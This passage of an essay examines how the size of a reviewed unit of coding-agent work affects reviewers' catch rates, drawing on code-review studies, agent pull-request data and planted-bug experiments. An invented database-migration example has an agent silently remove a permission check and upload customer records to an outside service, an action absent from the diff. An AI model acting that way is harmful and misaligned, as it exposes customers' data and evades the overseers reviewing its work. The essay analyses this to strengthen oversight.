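# How the size of a reviewed unit of agent work changes what reviewers catch

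## What a unit of review is and why its size might matter

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks by running commands and editing files, often for hours and often with nobody watching. A reviewer, either a person or another model, usually checks the work before it goes into use. A *unit of review* is the piece of work that a reviewer judges in one decision. It can range from a single command the agent wants to run to everything the agent did overnight.

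Advice to programmers about unit size predates coding agents and mostly favours small units. Agents have made the question more pressing, mainly because they produce so much code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an internal project in which three engineers directing Codex, the company's coding agent, had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests after five months. (A pull request is a change submitted for review before it joins a project.) That works out to about 670 lines per pull request, ignoring any that later ones deleted or rewrote. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had more than 2,000 lines a day to read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the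 code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

### How an agent works and what a reviewer sees

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a coding agent works. The program sends the user's request to a language model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a response with no tool call. A *step* is one such action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. A *run* is the full sequence of steps on one task, which research papers call a trajectory.

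Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for its coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Only the edit changes the code, so a reviewer who looks at the code afterwards does not see the other five steps.

Reviewers can look at different units of an agent's work. They may see a single command before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves file edits and commands one by one. In its auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions by risk) reviews most of them in the background and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in auto mode, so the reviewer of a single step is now often a model. Reviewers may also see a *plan*, which the agent proposes before it edits any source file. After the work, they may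 see the *change*, or diff, which shows the lines added, removed or altered between two versions of the code and is what a pull request contains. They may read the *trace*, the record of the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as consisting of reasoning and action steps. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine, whether or not anyone reads it. Or reviewers may see only the finished result, such as passing tests and a new page that loads.

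Most developers seem to review the code but not the record of what the agent did. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspect diffs and 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: limits set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. The developers talked most about review afterwards. They rarely monitored live, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had already split their tasks into small pieces, so each run was short and a glance seemed enough. Live monitoring may be more common than these interviews suggest, since 57% of respondents to Wu and colleagues'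 later survey said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. But both studies rely on developers' own reports, and the survey answer doesn't show how closely anyone watches.

The choice of unit also determines when the reviewer can intervene. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe two extremes for agents that do multi-step computer tasks, such as booking a trip. If the user confirms only at the end, one early error can spoil everything that follows and force a restart, while confirming every step can take as long as doing the task by hand, or longer.

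### Lines, steps and purposes

A unit can be large in the number of lines it changes, the number of steps the agent took, or the number of separate purposes it serves.

The size of a change is traditionally measured in lines. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for the company's engineers ("CL" is its term for a change), says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large. The number of files matters too, since a 200-line change might be fine in one file but too large across 50. The guide considers the right size to be one self-contained change, and treats focus as more important than line count. For example, moving and renaming a class should be a separate change from fixing a bug in that class. A change that serves several unrelated purposes is a *tangled change*, even if it is only 40 lines long.

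The choice of measure also affects comparisons between agents and people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), a large study of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that people's pull requests tend to change more lines and touch more files than agents' do. The gap in files was 0.45 on the Cliff's delta scale, which means that when one human and one agent pull request are picked at random, the chance that the human one touches more files is 45 percentage points higher than the chance that the agent one does. The gap in commits, the saved versions that make up a pull request, was larger still. The study concludes that agents' pull requests differ from people's less in how many lines they change than in how they spread the changes over commits and files.

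Steps are harder to see than lines, and the number of steps in a run can be unrelated to the number of lines it produces. In OpenAI's *Event Replay*, a recorded talk from late 2025, OpenAI engineer Aaron Friel describes setting Codex to work on a problem one evening and finding it still running the next morning. The seven-hour run produced a diff of about 500 lines, after what Friel remembered as more than 200 turns of working on the tests, running them and trying again. Friel merged the result.

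The number of steps in Friel's 200 turns depends on what a turn is, and companies define it differently. For Bolin, a turn covers everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, and it can hold hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, a turn is one pass through the loop, which may hold one or several tool calls. The narrower meaning fits better here, because Friel was away for much of the run and the 200 turns can hardly have been 200 exchanges with a user. By that definition, the run had at least 200 steps and probably many more.

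This piece of work was medium-sized in lines by Google's standard, but very large in steps. It seems to have had a single purpose, since Friel speaks of one concrete objective. The final diff had fewer than three lines per turn, so only the trace could show what else happened in those seven hours. Running time doesn't reliably indicate the number of lines either. In the same talk, Friel showed a run of about 12 hours that began with an empty directory and ended with a complete rewrite of an existing tool in another programming language. Nicholson (2025) also describes this run in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*.

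### An invented example: the database move

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent takes 300 steps and delivers a pull request of 1,200 lines. The tests pass and the new database works, but two things have gone wrong.

Somewhere in the 1,200 lines, the agent removed a permission check, so any logged-in user can now open any customer's record. This fault is visible in the change itself to a reviewer who reaches the right line.

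The other fault is in what the agent did during the run, not in the change it submitted. The agent copied customer records into a temporary file and, some steps later, uploaded that file to an outside service to convert its format. Neither the file nor the service appears in the pull request. Wu and colleagues point to the same gap in real work, where a command can delete data or a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the code.

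The company could, for example, review 300 separate actions, one trace of all 300 steps, one plan at the start, one pull request of 1,200 lines, or twelve pull requests of 100 lines each. Splitting the single pull request into twelve makes each unit smaller, but still no reviewer would see the upload. Someone reviewing the individual actions would be shown both faults, because the edit that removed the check was also one of the actions.

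### Catch rate, false alarms and prevalence

Three quantities describe how well a review works. The *catch rate* is the share of the faults present that reviewers notice. A *false alarm* is sound work that a reviewer reports as faulty. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed units that contain a fault. The size of the unit can alter all three, and it alters prevalence even if reviewers behave the same way, because a unit that contains more work is more likely to contain at least one fault.

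Consider a hypothetical body of work with ten faults, divided either into 200 units or into 2,000, with no two faults in the same unit. For simplicity, the example assumes that in both cases the reviewer catches seven of the ten faults and wrongly reports one in ten sound units as faulty.

| | 200 large units | 2,000 small units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units with a fault | 10 | 10 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 0.5% |
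| Faults caught | 7 | 7 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% |
| False alarms | 19 | 199 |
| Share of all reports that are correct | 27% | 3% |

The catch rate is the same in both columns, but the reviewer on the right raises ten times as many false alarms, and someone has to look into each of them. A real reviewer would probably raise fewer false alarms on a ten-line unit than on a hundred-line one, so the right-hand column probably overstates the total. Prevalence falls regardless of the false-alarm rate, because dividing the work into smaller units adds sound units without adding faults. In the database move, for example, the upload is one of 300 actions.

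Calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many faults there were, which usually means researchers planted them. Records of ordinary code review more often yield a different measure, *defect density*, which is the number of defects reviewers find per 1,000 lines.

### The case for small units

The argument for reviewing agent work in small, frequent pieces has five premises.

1. **Reviewers notice a smaller share of faults as the unit grows.** Harold, in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, a short note for engineers at Google, asks whether a reader of a 40-file pull request would notice one "if" statement with its logic reversed. Harold's contrast is a pull request that changes only that statement and its test, where the mistake is more obvious. The missing permission check, one deletion in 1,200 lines, is a fault of this sort.

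2. **Reviewing more units does not make each review more careless.** Approving the database move action by action takes 300 decisions. The premise is that the 290th gets the same care as the tenth.

3. **A small unit still contains what is needed to recognise the fault.** The deletion of a permission check is a fault only if no other code now does the checking, and the reviewer has to be able to tell. The upload command shows a file name and an address, and the reviewer has to know, or find out, that the file holds customer records. Google sets a lower limit on size for something like this reason: a change should be self-contained, and the tests for new code belong in the same change as the code.

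4. **Seeing the steps reveals faults that the result hides.** This is a claim about units made of steps, and the number of lines does not come into it. The upload appears in the list of commands and in the trace. It appears nowhere in the pull request, however finely the company divides it.

5. **The check comes before the harm.** Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can go back to the earlier version. Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. A reviewer who rejects the pull request keeps the missing permission check away from customers. The uploaded records are already on someone else's server, and only a check before that command could have kept them off it.

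## What code-review records show about the size of a change

Programmers usually cite evidence from records of ordinary code review for premise 1, that reviewers notice a smaller share of faults as the unit grows. Companies and open-source projects already keep these records, so researchers can compare thousands of small and large changes without running an experiment. The records nearly always show something getting worse as changes grow, but it is much harder to tell whether reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults.

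### The Cisco study

The best-known numbers come from Cisco Systems. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, the company's audio and video conferencing software, before it entered the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account by the firm that ran the study, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. If those figures are right, the average review covered 1,280 lines, so some must have been very large.

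The firm was SmartBear, which sells Code Collaborator, the tool the developers used for their reviews. The tool showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects logged. SmartBear analysed the data and published the results in its book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study looked at lightweight review "using our tool". SmartBear also advertises the study on a page of customer praise.

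Reviewers logged defects in the tool, but SmartBear did not fully trust those logs. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the book's chapter on the study, reports that SmartBear instead picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and went through the discussion in each one. It counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counted as well as a restored permission check. Reviewers in the sample found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines. They found none in 61% of the reviews and between 10 and 130 per 1,000 lines in the rest.

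Defect density was often several times the average in reviews under 200 lines and fell steeply above that. SmartBear's explanation was that reviewers with more code to read do a worse job on each file, because nobody wants to spend weeks on a review. It concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, and advised reviewers to read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

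SmartBear had an interest in a good result, though advice to keep reviews short seems unlikely to sell more of its software. The conflict of interest matters more for the study's claim that lightweight review works as well as formal inspection meetings and takes far less time. The study had no comparison group to test that claim.

### Why defect density is not a catch rate

Nobody knew how many defects the MeetingPlace changes contained, so the study could not measure what share of them reviewers caught. The density of defects found can fall for reasons other than worse reviewing.

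Large changes may contain fewer defects per line. For example, a change that renames a class in 50 files is long but mostly mechanical. Suppose a reviewer finds two of the four defects in a 100-line change and eight of the ten in a 1,000-line change. The number of defects found per 1,000 lines drops from 20 to 8, even though the share of defects caught rises from 50% to 80%.

Dividing by the number of lines to calculate defect density also causes a problem. One defect is a density of 50 per 1,000 lines in a 20-line change, but only 1 in a 1,000-line change. If reviewers found exactly one defect in every change, a plot of density against size would still drop steeply and then flatten out, which is roughly the pattern SmartBear reported.

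SmartBear took low density as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large, but as a sign of good code when the author had added explanatory notes before the review. About 15% of the reviews had such notes. Density in those reviews never went above 30, and most often it was zero. Either the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less careful. SmartBear looked through 300 of these reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising questions about other parts of the code, so it concluded that the authors had fixed the defects themselves. The blog post leans towards the explanation that the notes made reviewers less careful. SmartBear may have been right about both the large changes and the annotated ones, but it needed evidence beyond the density figures to decide.

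### What a time limit does on its own

SmartBear's figures also allow a more mundane explanation for the fall. The number of defects reviewers found *per hour* hardly depended on the size of the change. This rate was below 20 in 94% of reviews, and SmartBear tells readers to expect about 15, with higher rates only in reviews of fewer than about 150 lines.

Suppose new code contains 50 defects per 1,000 lines, the lowest rate SmartBear says to expect. Suppose also that a reviewer finds at most 15 defects an hour and stops after one hour.

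| Lines in the change | Defects present | Most a reviewer can find in an hour | Density found (per 1,000 lines) | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 100% |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100% |
| 300 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 38 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 30% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 15 | 13 | 25% |

The reviewer in this example is equally skilled and attentive at every size. The reviewer runs out of time at 300 lines, and beyond that both density and catch rate fall in proportion to length. The last row uses the size of the pull request in the database example.

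Premise 1 is therefore true in this example, but only because the reviewer's time is limited. Splitting the change helps here only if the reviewer also gets more time. If the company splits a 1,000-line change into five changes of 200 lines, each takes 40 minutes, and the reviewer can find all 50 defects in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the reviewer still has only one hour for all five, they find 15. A reviewer who reads the undivided change in four sittings can also find all 50. Real reviewers miss things in short changes too, and long changes may well be harder to understand. But the time limit alone produces a drop of the kind SmartBear saw, and SmartBear's data cannot show whether size also contributes.

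SmartBear's finding about reading speed has the same weakness. Defect density was below average in 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour. But density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour while reading 450 lines an hour has a density of 33 per 1,000 lines, close to the study's average of 32. If reviewers find defects at that same hourly rate however fast they read, those who read faster than about 450 lines an hour will fall below the average by arithmetic alone.

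If reading time is the limit, the total amount of code matters more than how a team divides it. The engineers in OpenAI's internal project would each have had more than 2,000 lines to read a day, which would take at least four to seven hours at SmartBear's recommended speed. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a short paper from Microsoft by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that developers spend about six hours a week reviewing other people's changes. That is enough time for 1,800 to 3,000 lines at the same speed, and dividing the code into smaller pull requests would not close the gap.

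### Popular figures without a source

The Cisco study could not have produced the often repeated figure that a reviewer who reads 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes will find 70 to 90% of the defects. Calculating that percentage requires a count of all the defects present, which SmartBear didn't have. The claim tends to appear next to a mention of the study, but it is in neither SmartBear's article on the study nor the blog post on the book chapter.

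There seems to be no study behind another popular claim, that reviewers catch 87% of bugs in changes under 100 lines and only 28% in changes over 1,000. If true, it would directly support premise 1. The 87% may be a misremembered figure from the Cisco study, where it is the share of fast reviews with below-average defect density, but this is a guess.

### Useful comments at Microsoft, missed bugs at Mozilla

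Other researchers have used measures that do not divide by the number of lines. In a 2015 study at Microsoft, Bosu, Greiler and Bird found that the share of review comments that are useful falls as a change touches more files, according to Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Czerwonka and colleagues, one of whom worked on the 2015 study, write that the decline becomes noticeable only at 20 or more files. Most changes of a reasonable size by the standards of Google's guide touch far fewer files than that.

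The reviewer's familiarity with the code seems to matter more. When reviewers had never seen that part of the code, the people who wrote the changes judged 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By the third review of the same part, they judged 67% useful.

The share of useful comments doesn't measure how many faults reviewers catch, either. A reviewer who makes one useful comment on a 40-file change and misses nine faults scores 100%. Czerwonka and colleagues also report that only about 15% of the comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

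*Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, came closer to counting what reviewers missed. The researchers examined 28,127 reviews of changes that went into the code of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in 2013. For each later bug fix, an algorithm found the earlier change that had last touched the lines the fix removed or replaced. If that change was already in the code when somebody reported the bug, the algorithm marked it as the cause, and the researchers counted its review as having missed a bug. By this count, 54% of reviews missed at least one.

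Reviewers were more likely to miss bugs in larger changes, both across Mozilla's code and in each of its three largest modules. This held after the researchers allowed for the number of files, the reviewer's experience and the length of the reviewer's queue. If they used natural logarithms, their estimate means that reviewers were about 23 percentage points more likely to miss a bug in a change with ten times as many lines. Size and all the other factors together explained only about 13% of the variation. Reviewers with more requests waiting also missed bugs more often, which fits the idea that time is the limiting factor.

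A large change has more bugs to miss. Suppose code contains 10 bugs per 1,000 lines and reviewers catch 70% of them in changes of every size, missing three per 1,000 lines. If the missed bugs are spread at random, about 14% of 50-line changes and about 78% of 500-line changes will contain at least one. A study that measures only whether reviewers missed any bugs would find a strong effect of size, even though reviewers caught the same share of bugs in small and large changes.

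The method also produces some errors. A long change has more lines that a later fix could touch, so the algorithm is more likely to wrongly identify it as the cause of a bug. When Kononenko and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 39 of 429 suspected causes were only changes to formatting, comments or blank lines. The study also counted every entry in Mozilla's bug tracker as a bug, although some are requests for new features.

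The study is also of limited use for agent work because it covers no change as large as the 1,200-line database move. The median Mozilla change was 34 lines long, and the researchers excluded the largest 5%, which meant everything over 650 lines. The exclusion was reasonable, since the largest change was an imported library of about 1.1 million lines.

I would not throw this evidence out.

The Cisco, Microsoft and Mozilla results agree in direction, and they would be surprising if size made no difference. But a steady catch rate and a shortage of time could produce much the same records. Experiments with planted faults can distinguish between these explanations.

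### How large agents' pull requests are

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset collected from GitHub. The November 2025 release, used in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026), holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents, including 33,596 with full records of comments, reviews and commits. Agents have improved a great deal since then and take on longer tasks, so today's pull requests may differ. The detailed records also come from fairly popular projects, whereas most agent pull requests go to projects with very few followers (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*).

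*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 6,700 of the pull requests in these records into four equal groups by size, with boundaries at 51, 124 and 324 changed lines. Half therefore changed no more than about 124 lines, close to what Google considers reasonable, and roughly a quarter were in or above the range where SmartBear says to stop. OpenAI's internal project averaged about 670 lines per pull request, well above that median, although a few huge changes can raise an average.

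Whether agents make larger changes than people depends on whether the unit measured is a commit or a pull request. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that commits made with an agent's help add more lines, in more files, than commits by people alone. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found that people's pull requests are larger than agents'. Both can be true because agents' pull requests contain fewer commits. For example, a pull request with one 90-line commit is smaller than one with five 30-line commits, which total 150 lines.

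### Size and merging

Agents' larger pull requests are less likely to get merged. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) compared the 24,014 merged pull requests in the detailed AIDev records with the 9,582 unmerged ones. The unmerged ones tended to change more lines (Cliff's delta 0.17) and more files (0.10). The two groups differed more in failed automated checks (0.24) than in either measure of size.

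Pooling the agents could have distorted this result. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and had 83% of its own merged, against 43% for GitHub's Copilot, so any habit peculiar to Codex will affect the total. In another set of 71,677 pull requests, *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) found that a gap linked to co-authorship went from minus 21.8 percentage points to plus 23.7 when Codex was left out. The pattern for size, though, seems to hold. *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) looked at each agent separately and, according to Farrag, found a negative relation with size for every one.

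Many merge decisions involve little or no review, so the merge records don't support the conclusion that reviewers find more wrong with large changes, which would count against premise 1, or that large changes overwhelm reviewers, which would count for it.

Many agent pull requests were merged with nobody but the submitter involved. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitting account also did the merging for 78% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58% of those submitted by people. In their statistical model of which agent pull requests get merged, facts about the submitter accounted for 76% of the explanatory weight, while all the measures related to size and commits together accounted for about 4%.

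Many merges were also too quick for a review on GitHub, with 28% of agents' pull requests merged in under a minute, Dao and colleagues found. The developer may have already read the code in another program. These quick merges were smaller than the others, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104. Small pull requests may do well partly because people accept them without checking them carefully.

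Rejections are no better as a record of faults. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible, and worked out the main reason for each rejection.

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Other reasons | 59 |

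Only 34 of the 562 pull requests, or 6%, failed mainly because someone pointed out that the code was wrong or unfinished. A maintainer rejected one of the others only for its size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". It counts as a large pull request that failed, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have found its faults.

Large pull requests can also fail because of merge conflicts, which occur when two changes alter the same code in incompatible ways. *AgenticFlict* (2026) examines these conflicts and recommends controlling the size of agents' changes to reduce them. This is a sound reason to keep changes small, but it is unrelated to whether reviewers catch faults.

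Small changes don't necessarily get merged sooner, either. According to Dao and colleagues, a 2022 study led by Gunnar Kudrjavets found that a change's size and its time to merge are only weakly correlated. Even a strong correlation would be little evidence for or against premise 1, because reviewers may approve a change quickly either because the code was easy to check or because they didn't check it.

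### Size, comments and review effort

Larger pull requests attract more discussion. Dao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of an agent pull request and its total number of reviews and comments, including those by bots. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also found that larger changes increase the burden on reviewers.

The relation is less general than that correlation suggests. Dao and colleagues tested how well size alone could identify the 20% of pull requests that needed the most discussion. They measured how often a pull request in that group ranked above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Size alone scored 0.93 on later pull requests but only 0.65 on projects absent from the training data. Much of the apparent effect of size probably came from differences between projects, since some have both bigger changes and reviewers who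 comment more.

More comments do not mean more faults caught. A change that is ten times longer and gets twice as many comments has a fifth as many comments per line, perhaps because the reviewer got tired or because most of the lines were routine. At Mozilla, reviews with more comments from the reviewer were slightly more likely to have missed a bug. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who comments a lot may already be worried about the change.

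It is also unclear how comments relate to merging. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge. But in the model by Yoshioka and colleagues, each additional reviewer comment lowered the odds of merging by 2.8% for agents' pull requests and raised them by 2.7% for people's. A first review may mean that a maintainer is interested, while a long discussion of an agent's code may mean that the code needs a lot of correction.

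Pull requests often have no comments to count. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from popular projects and excluded 1,249 because no human had commented on them. Comments on specific lines are even rarer. Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had none, whether an agent or a person had written it. A lack of comments is ambiguous because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opens the file.

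Some studies define a large change as a sign of poor review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests and counted any change of more than 500 lines as a "review smell", a warning sign of poor review. Under this definition, a 600-line change counts against the quality of the review even if the reviewer caught every problem in it.

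Farrag analysed 92,042 comments on specific lines of agents' pull requests, from December 2024 to September 2026. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named an existing function, file or other item that the change did not touch. The true share is probably higher, since the automatic method misses many such references. In one case, an agent had written documentation around one function, and the reviewer pointed out that a different function, defined in a file outside the change, was more commonly used. This bears on premise 3, that a small unit still contains what a reviewer needs. The reviewer had to know about the other function already, because no way of dividing up the pull request would have shown it.

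### Faults that surface after merging

The code's history after merging is better evidence of what reviewers missed. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Popescu and colleagues studied about 110,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025 and found that developers later changed agents' code more than code written by people. Both findings can be true because people rewrite code for many reasons besides fixing bugs.

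Both comparisons are between agents and people, and neither would show how well reviewers did. If agents' code has fewer later bugs, the agents may have made fewer mistakes or the reviewers may have caught more of them. To calculate a catch rate, we need to count the faults reviewers caught before merging and the faults they missed in the same pull requests. Comments and revisions roughly indicate the first count, and later bug fixes roughly indicate the second. Comparing these counts across pull requests of different sizes would test premise 1 far more directly than merge rates do, although it would still miss faults that nobody has found yet.

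## Experiments on splitting and ordering code changes

Researchers who plant bugs in code can directly measure the share that reviewers catch. They can also show the same code to different reviewers in different forms, which the records of ordinary code review rarely allow. A few such experiments bear on premise 1, that reviewers notice a smaller share of faults as the unit grows, and their results are mixed. In one, developers caught 59% of the bugs in a small change and 35% of those in larger changes. In another, splitting a change in two did not help reviewers catch more bugs.

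### One change or several

Suppose that the 1,200 lines in the database example serve three unrelated purposes: 700 connect the program to the new database, 300 rename a class, and 200 tidy up the login code, including the deletion of the permission check. The agent could submit everything as one tangled change or as three pull requests with one purpose each. In the tangled change, a reviewer who sees the deletion may assume that the new database now checks permissions. In a pull request described only as tidying up the login code, that explanation is less plausible.

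The company could instead cut the 1,200 lines into twelve blocks of 100. Most blocks would hold part of the code for one purpose, and some would hold parts of the code for two. A split can therefore make units shorter, give each unit a single purpose, or do both. An experiment that does both can't show which of them mattered.

### Splitting 100 lines in two

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 people to review about 100 changed lines in a small Java game used for teaching. Twelve were professional developers and the rest were graduate students. The lines did two things: they gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and they moved a method from all the enemy classes into their parent class. Half the participants got a single pull request with everything in it. The other half got two pull requests, one for each purpose.

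The researchers had planted three bugs. Before the review, every participant wrote three small features for the game so that they would already be familiar with the code. Participants had no time limit and could browse the rest of the project on GitHub.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 |
| Bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| Catch rate | 48% | 40% |
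| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

The group with two pull requests found slightly fewer bugs, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Both groups took about the same time and did about equally well on questions about the purpose of the change.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large gain. Based on the standard deviations that di Biase and colleagues report, splitting would have had to raise the catch rate from 48% to about 75% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A gain that large was barely possible, because only one participant found the third bug, and a reviewer who finds only the other two scores 67%. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of splitting that runs from a drop of 26 percentage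 points in the catch rate to a rise of 12, so splitting might have helped a little here, but probably not a lot.

The change was also short to begin with, at about 100 lines, which is a reasonable size by Google's guide. The experiment therefore tests the effect of mixing purposes much more than the effect of length, and it doesn't show how well reviewers catch a fault late in a long change.

The clearest difference was in false alarms. Six of the 14 people who reviewed the tangled change reported a problem that did not exist, compared with one of the 14 who reviewed separate pull requests. One of the six complained that only one class used a certain method, when other enemy classes used it too. The researchers calculate p = 0.03, but they tested several outcomes without correcting for this. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for counts this small, gives about 0.08. I would want to see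 this repeated before relying on it.

In this experiment, reviewers with twice as many units raised fewer false alarms in total. In the hypothetical table of 200 and 2,000 units, false alarms rose with the number of units, so if this result holds up, small units look better than they did in the table.

Screen recordings suggest a reason. People with separate pull requests looked up the surrounding code more often, opening files that called the changed code or were called by it. All but three of them did this repeatedly. These reviewers seem to have looked up what was missing from the small units, which bears on premise 3, that a small unit still contains what the reviewer needs. di Biase and colleagues think the extra searching made their reports more accurate. The recordings support that only weakly, because three of the six false alarms about the tangled change came from people who had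 begun by looking at the surrounding code.

An earlier study by Tao and Kim was more favourable to splitting. Di Biase and colleagues, who call its evaluation preliminary, report that students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate and took a similar amount of time.

### Small and large changes

The best direct evidence for premise 1 comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, each reviewed three changes to a text editor. They saw 31 lines containing three bugs in the small change, 233 lines containing ten bugs in one large change, and 490 lines containing nine bugs in the other. The researchers had planted most of the bugs. Reviewers again had no time limit.

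Some of the bugs were *delocalised*, meaning that a reviewer has to consider several parts of the code together to find them, or finds them much more easily that way. For example, a line may pass two values to a method in the wrong order. The line looks fine until the reviewer compares it with the method's definition elsewhere in the code.

| | Small change | Large changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate, all bugs | 59% | 35% |
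| Catch rate, bugs visible in one place | 50% | 38% |
| Catch rate, delocalised bugs | 76% | 27% |
| Catch rate, swapped values only | 76% | 35% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the other bugs differed in kind and difficulty. Reviewers were about half as likely to notice swapped values in the 490-line change as in the small one. But this comparison rests on only one such bug in the small change and two in the large one. The small change also had only three parts, so the two places a reviewer had to compare were close together.

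Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, even though reviewers always saw the small change first. They found the swapped values 34% of the time when the 490-line change was their first large review and 36% of the time when it was their second.

It is harder to rule out that reviewers rushed the longer changes. They spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line change. Some of the faster reading was reasonable, since the longest change contained a lot of code that had only moved. But reviewers who spent more time found more bugs, roughly one more for every extra 15 minutes. Under the fixed-time reading of the Cisco study, reviewers ran out of time, whereas these reviewers had no time limit and chose when to stop.

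Baum and colleagues also tested whether large changes overload *working memory*, which holds information while people process it. Forty-five participants took a test of remembering letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised bugs (a rank correlation of 0.24), but scores were unrelated to how many of the other bugs people found (-0.01). This fits the idea that working memory limits what reviewers can notice across distant parts of the code.

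The study doesn't establish that overload caused the drop in catch rate. If overload were the cause, people with lower scores should have been affected most by the large changes, and the researchers found no reliable sign of that. They cannot tell whether reviewers tried hard and were overloaded or put in less effort than the larger changes needed.

The deleted permission check is a delocalised fault, because whether the deletion matters depends on code elsewhere. If the code that relied on the check is 800 lines earlier, the reviewer has to remember it or go back to it. Splitting the change could make this harder by putting the deletion and that code in different pull requests.

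Baum and colleagues also compared orders that kept related parts together with orders that scattered them. Eighteen reviewers saw one large change in a good order and another in a bad one, with each file kept whole in both. They found an average of 9.1 bugs an hour in the good order and 6.3 in the bad one, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The other comparisons of order showed no clear difference either. Reviewers did notice the scattering. When asked which of their two large changes was more complicated, 26 picked the one in the theoretically worse order and 13 picked the other.

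Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews. They had done worse on the small change, on average, so the people who finished were probably better reviewers than most. A participant who loses patience with an experiment can close the browser, but at work they might just approve the change.

### The last file

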